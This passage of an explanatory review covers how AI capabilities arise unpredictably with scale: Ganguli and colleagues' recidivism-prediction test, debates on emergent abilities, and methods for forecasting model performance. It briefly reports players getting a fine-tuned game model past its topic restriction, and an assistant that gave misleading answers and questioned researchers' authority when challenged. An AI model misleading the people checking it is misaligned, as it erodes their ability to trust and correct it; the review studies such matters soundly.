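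Ganguli and colleagues gave the same task to Anthropic's language models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights. They reused a short description that other researchers had written for human volunteers. It lists the defendant's sex, age, charge, earlier convictions and juvenile record, and ends with the question of whether the person will commit another crime within two years. A second version also includes the defendant's race. They first showed the model 50 cases with their outcomes, then compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" for each new defendant.

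Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63 percent, against 66 percent for COMPAS. Including race made no significant difference to it. To measure bias, the team used the false-positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the system had predicted would, and divided the rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants:

$$R = \frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}}}{\text{FPR}_{\text{white}}}.$$

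A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups suffer this mistake equally often. COMPAS had a ratio of 1.92. The largest language model had a ratio of 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race.

The last number doesn't match a footnote, which gives the underlying rates as 30 percent for Black defendants and 12.6 percent for white defendants, a ratio of 2.38. Either ratio is higher than the one for COMPAS. But the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did, whose rates were 45 and 24 percent.

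The team cautioned that data sets of this kind contain measurement errors and biases, so results from them are weak evidence of what would happen in a real court. They also noted that fairness has many definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. On another measure, the ratio of accuracy between the two groups, the models showed no clear trend with size. The researchers opposed using language models for this purpose and chose the task because the harm would be obvious.

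The experiment does show that developers' intentions are a poor guide to what a model can do. Anyone with access to a general language model could have used 50 examples and a borrowed paragraph to turn it into a crude and biased risk-scoring tool, and no standard test would have revealed this in advance.

The result is weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that models probably have many undiscovered skills of this kind. The researchers picked the task themselves, and one success is little indication of how many other such skills exist. They couldn't separate what the model had learned in training from what it picked up from the 50 cases. ProPublica's data had also been public for years, and the paper doesn't report checking whether the models had trained on it.

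Accuracy in the experiment increased with model size, and the false-positive ratio rose smoothly from about 12 billion weights. These results show gradual change in an ability no one had tested, although the paper speaks of "abrupt emergence" in discussing the experiment. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2023), Ganguli said that researchers couldn't tell in which applications a capability for harm would arise, whether smoothly or unpredictably.

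### AI Dungeon

The paper's real-world example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. According to Ganguli and colleagues, players found inputs that got the game to discuss any topic, which gave them a back door to the full range of GPT-3's capabilities.

The evidence for "full range" is thin. The paper cites a 2020 tweet by Nick Walton, the game's creator, who had noticed people using the game to test GPT-3. Walton called it a poor test, partly because the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt. Still, players were getting the fantasy game to produce text unrelated to fantasy. Fine-tuning had changed what the model tended to write about but left its other abilities in place. The case illustrates a failure to restrict abilities, many of which GPT-3's developers already knew about.

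### Open-ended outputs

To illustrate unpredictable outputs, the team asked an AI assistant to say something offensive. It responded with a list of offences by other AI systems and got some of the facts wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority.

They also measured toxicity by having models of different sizes continue 1,000 text snippets from the internet, half of them toxic, and scoring the results with an automatic detector. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size. They say DeepMind had seen a very similar trend, but DeepMind's paper, *Scaling Language Models*, found it only when the prompt was itself toxic. Without a prompt, Gopher's toxicity was low and didn't rise with size. This part of the argument is about what models tend to do more than what they can do, and developers can plan for a smooth trend.

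### Why companies build what they can't foresee

The economic argument starts from the scaling laws, which let a company calculate the cost of reaching a given loss. A lower loss usually means a more useful model, so the company can expect a fairly predictable return. It doesn't need to know which search queries or programming jobs will benefit, because its income depends on the average over all of them. But it can't list the harmful things the model might do, because the scaling laws don't predict specific behaviors. The company therefore has a strong reason to build and release the model and only a vague idea of the consequences. Scientific curiosity and prestige add to the pressure.

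The claim that developers can predict a model's loss is well supported, but the link between loss and usefulness is looser. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss tracks capability closely as long as the training data stay the same, while *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* shows that a lower loss doesn't always improve results on a task. A large company with hundreds of uses for a model can tolerate this, but a startup that needs one particular ability is taking a bigger risk than the argument suggests.

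The paper cites the rapid spread of such models as evidence that the incentives were working. A September 2022 Anthropic policy memo based on the paper shows that companies in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel had built nine more language models of roughly GPT-3's scale by January 2022, less than two years after GPT-3. That fits the economic explanation, but the spread would look much the same if the companies had only wanted to keep up with OpenAI.

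The paper's examples of harm include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful language, and language models that repeated private information from their training data. Neither harm required a sudden gain in ability, because developers had released systems that accept any input and had no common standards for testing them.

Unpredictability is also bad for business, because a model can embarrass its maker. Ganguli and colleagues list safety problems, along with the cost of training and the shortage of engineers, among the barriers to building and releasing these models. They don't estimate how much such worries would slow anyone down. They predicted that more organisations would build ever-larger models and have strong motives to deploy them.

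### What the paper proposed

Ganguli and colleagues made five proposals:

- Governments should give academics access to large-scale computing. Training a frontier model then cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, against $5 billion for the Large Hadron Collider.
- Developers should get better at "red teaming", in which people attack a model to find its harmful behaviour before release, and should publish their methods.
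- Companies and governments should try new forms of oversight, such as board members who represent civil society.
- Funders should pay for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for new capabilities instead of measuring known ones.
- Researchers should find out how often abrupt jumps occur, on what kinds of task, and whether anything gives warning of them.

Later in 2022, Anthropic published a large collection of red-team attacks, and in 2023 it described a trust of outsiders that could elect some of its directors. The United States began piloting a national computing resource for researchers in 2024. Researchers have studied jumps in capability intensively, but nobody has found a warning sign that works for tasks in general. Performance on two-digit addition gave some warning of three-digit addition, but only to people already testing arithmetic.

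## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Three curves were too few to show how often abilities jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens more examples from earlier research and called abilities that appear this way "emergent", the term still used today. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from how people had scored the answers. Scoring does explain many of them, but later experiments have found sudden changes that remain under smoother scoring, mostly in models far smaller than the ones people use.

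### A list of abilities and sizes

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition doesn't require a sudden change, since an ability that grew slowly from nothing would also meet it. But their graphs do show sudden changes, with scores staying close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rising well above it.

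Each point on these graphs is one trained model, and each line joins the models of one family, such as GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The horizontal axis is usually the computation that went into training, counted in arithmetic operations, because the number of weights can mislead when families differ. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's weights but took about as much computation to train. The researchers also made a table of the scale at which each ability had appeared, which includes these five:

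| Ability | Family | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Maths word problems with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
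| Comparing a word's meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, is on the list because the researchers counted techniques as well as tasks. With smaller LaMDA models, it did no better than asking for the answer directly. An ability can be listed in this table as having appeared long before a model has mastered it, as three-digit addition was for GPT-3 with 13 billion weights.

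The Word in Context test shows that even a model's developers can misread why it fails. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design, was trained with about eight times as much computation, and scored above chance.

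The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models, so the sizes in the table aren't fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more than twice as many weights did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion weights or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

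Wei and colleagues also warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, because a nearly correct answer gets no credit. They checked six tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise. They also didn't think scoring could fully explain the jumps, because some were on tasks where the model only had to choose between a few options.

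### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a correct answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the model gets credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{10}.$$

Someone who prefers partial credit could count the wrong symbols instead. On average there will be 10(1 − p) of them.

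| Chance of getting each symbol right | Whole answers right | Wrong symbols per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If these were four models of increasing size, the share of fully correct answers would rise sharply from almost zero, even though the number of wrong symbols fell steadily. A short test would make the jump look even sharper, because on 100 questions the weakest model would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

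Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built their argument on this calculation. A loss of L on a symbol means that the model gave it a probability of $e^{-L}$, so an answer of n symbols comes out right with probability

$$(e^{-L})^{n} = e^{-nL}.$$

Under the scaling laws, the loss L falls smoothly as models grow, but for long answers this score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The researchers knew that a model's errors aren't independent, but treating them as independent gave curves much like the published ones.

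The researchers first tested the idea by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of symbols that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they returned to all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. However, they had only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so neither their smooth curves nor the original addition curve can show what happens in that gap.

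The researchers next examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the jumps that Jason Wei had marked by hand appeared under one of two measures. One was an exact match with the correct answer, and the other was multiple-choice grading, which gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two measures, since common measures will appear often in any list. The researchers also ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose answers were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice grade jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

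They also warned that some jumps may be luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to look for one. (The paper puts the total at about a million, but its own figures don't multiply to that.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments designed to produce jumps. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead measured the share of photographs that a network rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, this "ability" rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row. These results show that a measure can create a jump. Finding out whether it did so on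 a particular language task requires rescoring that task.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper, however, disputes only some published examples and states that language models may have other abilities that do appear abruptly.

### Jumps that remain after rescoring

The calculation with ten symbols can't explain a jump on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading can also produce a sudden jump. A model's answer can change from wrong to right when the probability it gives the correct option rises only slightly, from just below that of the leading wrong option to just above it. On a long exam, however, models should start getting different questions right at different sizes, so the total score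 should rise fairly smoothly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These were the MMLU exams, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

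On the two sets of exams, the researchers also tried continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold as their accuracy. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, much as it had for LaMDA, but Du and colleagues showed that this could happen without any learning of the answers. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25 percent has a Brier score of

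$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75,$$

and lower scores are better. Until they reached the threshold, the models did no better than this. Presumably they were only becoming less confident in their wrong guesses.

This is good evidence that scoring doesn't create every threshold. But the curve bends more than it jumps, because performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The result also helps explain why an ability can seem to require a model of a certain size. If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, the scaling law ties each loss to a particular number of weights, so an ability that depends on the loss will first appear at a particular size. A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. Du and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens and passed the threshold, while models with up to 6 billion weights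 that trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer stayed close to chance. The 2.2 threshold holds only for this text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

Another objection is that users often need the whole answer to be right. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. The jump in the table matters to these users, even though it comes from multiplication, because they can use a model that gets 99 percent of its symbols right but not one that gets half right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. Partial credit can also reward a skill other than the one being tested. A model that only estimates the size of a sum will often get the first digits right, and its edit distance will improve as its estimates do, even if it can't add.

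Researchers also found the smooth measures after the fact. By 2023 they knew which tasks large models could do, and could look for a measure that improved steadily as models grew. To predict an ability before training, a developer would have had to choose the right task and the right measure, then decide how far to trust the trend. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the Stanford work had fully ruled out emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

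### Repeating the same training run

Luck can also produce a jump in a graph that shows only one trained model per size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained 200 models of each size on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, yet they tended to either succeed or fail. To test whether the scoring caused this split, the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer. The runs still fell into two groups.

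Models with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were. A group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, although most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. There was thus a real threshold for what a lucky run could learn, and someone who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated it.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took small models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset their last layers to random values 80 times, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to zero. At 10 percent, the copies split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 percent or higher. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored roughly at chance or better. A score near zero is much worse than guessing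 and comes from failing to give a valid option, so the split mostly reflects whether a copy learned the exam's format and has little to do with its knowledge of history or law.

The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, but the overall training losses of 80 such runs formed a single cluster. This is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform alike. However, the 80 runs involved resetting part of a finished model and briefly retraining it, which is very different from ordinary training.

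Models of the same size can also learn an ability at different points in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated string of text, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. When they learned it varied by seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

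At the same moment, some of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, went from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the tokens the task required. To check that this caused the improvement, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one, which then gained most of the ability without further training. The main tests used a single prompt each, though the researchers confirmed the pattern with more prompts. The largest of these models has less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether more complicated abilities arrive this way.

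### A stricter meaning of emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think AI researchers have been using the word "emergence" wrongly. They point out that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with abilities that appear abruptly. In complexity science, a system has an emergent property when a simpler, higher-level description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use bulk quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking any molecules.

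Emergence in this sense can be gradual, and a change can be abrupt without being emergent. For example, a program may do nothing useful until somebody adds the final loop, but its sudden success is expected once the program is complete. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the comparison with physical changes such as freezing. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model covers a vast number of interdependent weights and an enormous amount of human writing. Water molecules form ice by following simple rules, but a language model takes in structure from its training text, so training may in effect have programmed an ability that looks spontaneous.

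They argue that to show emergence, researchers would have to find a compressed description inside the network that the network itself uses. They discuss a small model that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They aren't convinced that even this model shows emergence, partly because a later study found that the representation amounted to a large collection of rules of thumb.

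The attention patterns Baherwani and colleagues describe are a step towards this kind of evidence, since they link a change in a model's answers to a specific change inside it. For someone testing a new model, though, a dangerous ability that the smaller, previous model lacked is a problem whether or not complexity scientists would call it emergent.

### Memorising first and generalising later

The OpenAI model that learned to add after researchers accidentally left it training for days is an example of grokking. As *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes it, a model trained repeatedly on the same examples soon memorises them but does badly on new ones. Much later, it learns a more general method, and its accuracy on new examples jumps.

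If grokking explains a sudden gain, the model should first go through a long period of doing well on examples from its training data and poorly on similar new ones. More training should then produce the jump without a larger model or more data. This is easy to check in small networks. Large language models, however, usually haven't come close to memorising their training text as a whole. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could still master particular patterns, such as addition, while the rest of its training is far from complete. One could test this by comparing the model's accuracy on sums that occur in its training text with its accuracy on sums that don't.

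*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* also reports sudden gains in models that saw each example only once. At first, these models did poorly on both training and test examples. Useful features formed gradually inside them during this time, and then they mastered the whole task at once. This account leads to a different prediction, that someone examining the network should find the features before its score rises. That would give some warning, at least to researchers who knew which features to look for.

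### A smooth curve made of jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how overall loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Its hypothesis is that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Under this hypothesis, models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.

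A simple case shows how this works. Imagine an endless list of skills, where a share 1/(k(k+1)) of all predictions requires skill number k. Half of all predictions then require the first skill, a sixth require the second and a twelfth require the third. The shares add up to 1 because each one equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms cancel. Suppose that a prediction costs a loss of 1 if the model lacks the skill and 0 if it has it. After learning the first n skills, the model has a loss of

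$$L_n = \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right) = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With nine skills the loss is 0.1, and with ten it is about 0.091. Over hundreds of skills, the steps become so small that the graph looks like a smooth curve. But on a test of only the tenth skill, every model with nine skills or fewer would fail completely, and every model with ten or more would succeed completely.

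In the general version, the share of predictions that use skill k is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss above its minimum is then roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to model size, which gives the familiar scaling law. Real models improve much more slowly than the one in the example. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in Pythia models, and at that rate halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

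They first tested the theory on artificial data designed to fit it. A small network was trained on 500 tasks. Each task was to tell whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 digits was odd or even. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The network learned individual tasks abruptly, generally starting with the more common ones, while its average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure.

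The theory predicts that the loss on some individual tokens will drop all at once as models grow, and Michaud and colleagues found such tokens in the Pythia models. On most tokens, however, the loss fell at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills, but with enough skills the theory can fit almost any curve. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth. They also acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per model size.

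A second prediction is that the frequency with which skills are used follows a power law, with a few common skills and many rare ones. To test this, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights mattered to predicting each one, assuming that tokens in the same group used the same skill. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes should have fallen off with an exponent of −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. But when the researchers applied the same method to their artificial data, where they knew the exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. Because the method was off by about 0.3 there, its result for the real tokens is weak evidence for or against the theory.

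The theory also predicts how the benefits of larger models and longer training should be related, but this prediction is less accurate. On the artificial data, the predicted exponent for training time was about 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training time. An alternative "Domino" model in that paper predicts that the two exponents are equal, which seems closer to published results but doesn't fully describe them either.

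Studies of training have also shown that a smooth average loss can hide many abrupt changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) grouped pieces of data on which a model's loss changed in similar ways, and found many abrupt gains that were invisible in the average. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found that the overall loss of versions of BERT, an older language model from Google, changed smoothly even as their performance on phrases changed abruptly. These studies don't show that models learn everything in jumps.

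Researchers are also using the theory to plan training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that repeating text adds no new rare skills. A larger model should therefore help less when there is little unique text. Developers can test this by varying model size and the amount of unique text separately.

### Abilities that need several skills

Michaud and colleagues' quantization model treats skills as independent, which they list among its limitations. Arora and Goyal proposed a different theory in 2023. As Michaud and colleagues describe it, predicting a piece of text requires combining several skills from an underlying set.

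Performance on a task that requires several skills could rise steeply as a model improves at each one. Suppose a word problem requires five skills and a model applies each one correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will solve about 8 percent of such problems. If its success with each skill rises to 90 percent, it will solve about 59 percent. The probabilities multiply just as they do for an answer of ten symbols, but here partial credit may not smooth the curve, because the answer can be a single digit.

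Researchers can check this idea by testing the skills separately in smaller models and comparing the product of the scores with the score on the whole problem. If the idea is right, problems that need more skills should also become solvable only in larger models. Wei and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment: building an artificial task out of simpler ones and measuring how each part improved as models grew.

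In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) built tasks of this kind, but followed a network during training instead of comparing networks of different sizes. They first gave it 64 separate tasks. It learned each one suddenly and tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier (rank correlation of −0.80). The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical task. They then used 32 tasks that each required two skills, one specific to the task and one shared by all the tasks. On one of these, the loss fell partway when the network learned one skill, levelled off, and fell again when it learned the other.

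They also found that frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which a network learns tasks. Computing the eighth power of a number is much easier for a network that can already square. In one experiment, the network usually learned simpler tasks before the more complex ones that built on them. When the researchers made the complex tasks five times as frequent as the simple ones, it learned most of the complex ones first.

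Michaud and colleagues had proposed that developers might predict when a skill would appear by estimating how often the skill helps to predict the training text. Minniti and colleagues' results suggest that developers would also need to know which other skills it builds on and whether the model could find a shortcut around them.

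## Forecasts of what a model will be able to do

Researchers can directly test whether people can foresee a model's abilities by having them write down predictions before the results are known. Most of the curves in the debate about emergence don't meet this test, because researchers drew them after the large models existed. A forecast can concern a model's loss, its score on a known test, the point at which it will gain a named ability, or abilities that nobody has thought to name. Forecasters who are good at one of these aren't necessarily good at the others.

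### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and fitted a scaling law to their losses on internal code kept out of the training data. It used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on that code shortly after the main training run began, without any partial results from the run, and the prediction was very close.

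They also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short programs in the language Python. The measure was the pass rate p, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. They found that, averaged over a group of problems, its logarithm roughly followed a power law in computation C:

$$-\text{mean}(\ln p) = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

Suppose a small model solves each problem in a group on 10 percent of its attempts. The negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is then 2.3. If this number halves with every tenfold increase in computation, it falls to 0.29 after three such increases, which corresponds to a pass rate of 75 percent.

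Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

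The method cannot predict an ability that small models lack completely, because their success rate would be zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI also published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders have to rely on its account of when it made them. The report gives no forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom tenth.

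OpenAI's example of an ability that is hard to predict is Hindsight Neglect, an entry in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A 90 percent chance of winning $10 against a 10 percent chance of losing $50 is a good bet even if the player loses, because it gains $4 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because in all of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

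### From computation to loss to score

A common way to forecast a test score has two steps. The first fits a scaling law to small models to predict loss from computation. The second fits an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from loss, with a floor at the score for guessing. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing training text, uses this method to compare data sets without training a large model on each.

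Suppose that the loss can't fall below 1.8, that the smallest model has a loss of 2.6, and that every hundredfold increase in computation halves the part above 1.8. Suppose also that, on a test with four options per question, the fitted curve is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{10(L - 2.1)}}.$$

| Computation (smallest model = 1) | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 25.5% |
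| 100 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 80% |

If the largest model's loss came out at 2.05 instead of 2.0, its accuracy would be 72 percent, so a small error in predicting loss becomes an eight-point error in predicting accuracy. The method also fails if the developer has only models with losses of 2.6 or more, because they all score within half a point of guessing and their results don't show where accuracy will start to rise.

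Because errors build up in this way, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) left out the middle step in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed and found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests followed a simple power law in computation. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights, this power law extrapolated better than the two-step method. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaced the loss with other measures taken early in training. It used the first 80,000 steps of a run to forecast accuracy at 1.4 million steps, which take about 18 times as much computation.

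Even predicting the loss is harder than OpenAI's success suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and could predict the loss of one with 268 million. When it extended the curves much further, fits to different samples of runs gave increasingly different predictions, mainly because small models give little evidence of the floor that the loss will approach. An accurate law also required trying about 256 combinations of training settings at each size, and with only four, no law was visible. OpenAI had made predictable scaling a large focus of the GPT-4 project, and a developer without that preparation shouldn't expect to predict the loss of a model trained with ten thousand times more compute.

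### How often the trends hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell, while performance on the other 28 was irregular.

A task whose scores scale predictably in one study may not do so in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean scaling law in the other. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39 percent figure applies to one collection of tests under the methods of the time, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques could improve on it.

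Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice test scores to the wrong options in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all falls on one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as the probability of the correct one.

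The team tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the options, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high, and the share was lower still for accuracy. Switching to the Brier score, which had smoothed out some of the famous jumps, didn't restore predictability. Shifts in probability among the wrong options also don't cancel out over many questions, since a shift matters only when it lets a wrong option overtake the right one.

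Krajewski and colleagues show that average scores on some tests are still predictable. But a developer first has to find out which tests these are, and check again after changing the data or the format of the questions.

### Abilities that weaker models barely have

Several methods try to forecast when a score will start to rise while the models at hand are still close to guessing. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests and found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent alone. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. They then predicted a model's score A on a harder task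 from these numbers, S₁ to S₃:

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} \approx \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha.$$

Model families differ in how much computation they need to reach a given level, but the formula treats models at the same level alike. This let the researchers put dozens of models on one curve instead of three to five. They fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. Scores that had seemed to jump, on tasks such as unscrambling words, followed a smooth but steep curve, and the weaker models were often enough to predict where it would rise. The method also used models that did much worse than GPT-4 to predict GPT-4's scores on agent tests, which involve taking many steps towards a goal.

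Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, because this is a stronger test than holding back existing results. The predictions held up well, including for Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open models. But the formulas require a model's scores on the standard tests, and for a model that doesn't exist yet, those scores have to be forecast too.

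Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from the observation that fine-tuning a model on a task makes its score begin to rise at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model. The more examples they used, the further the starting point moved. If E is the loss at which the score starts to rise and D the number of examples, they found that

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

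Researchers fitted this formula to fine-tuned models, then extrapolated it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when a model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

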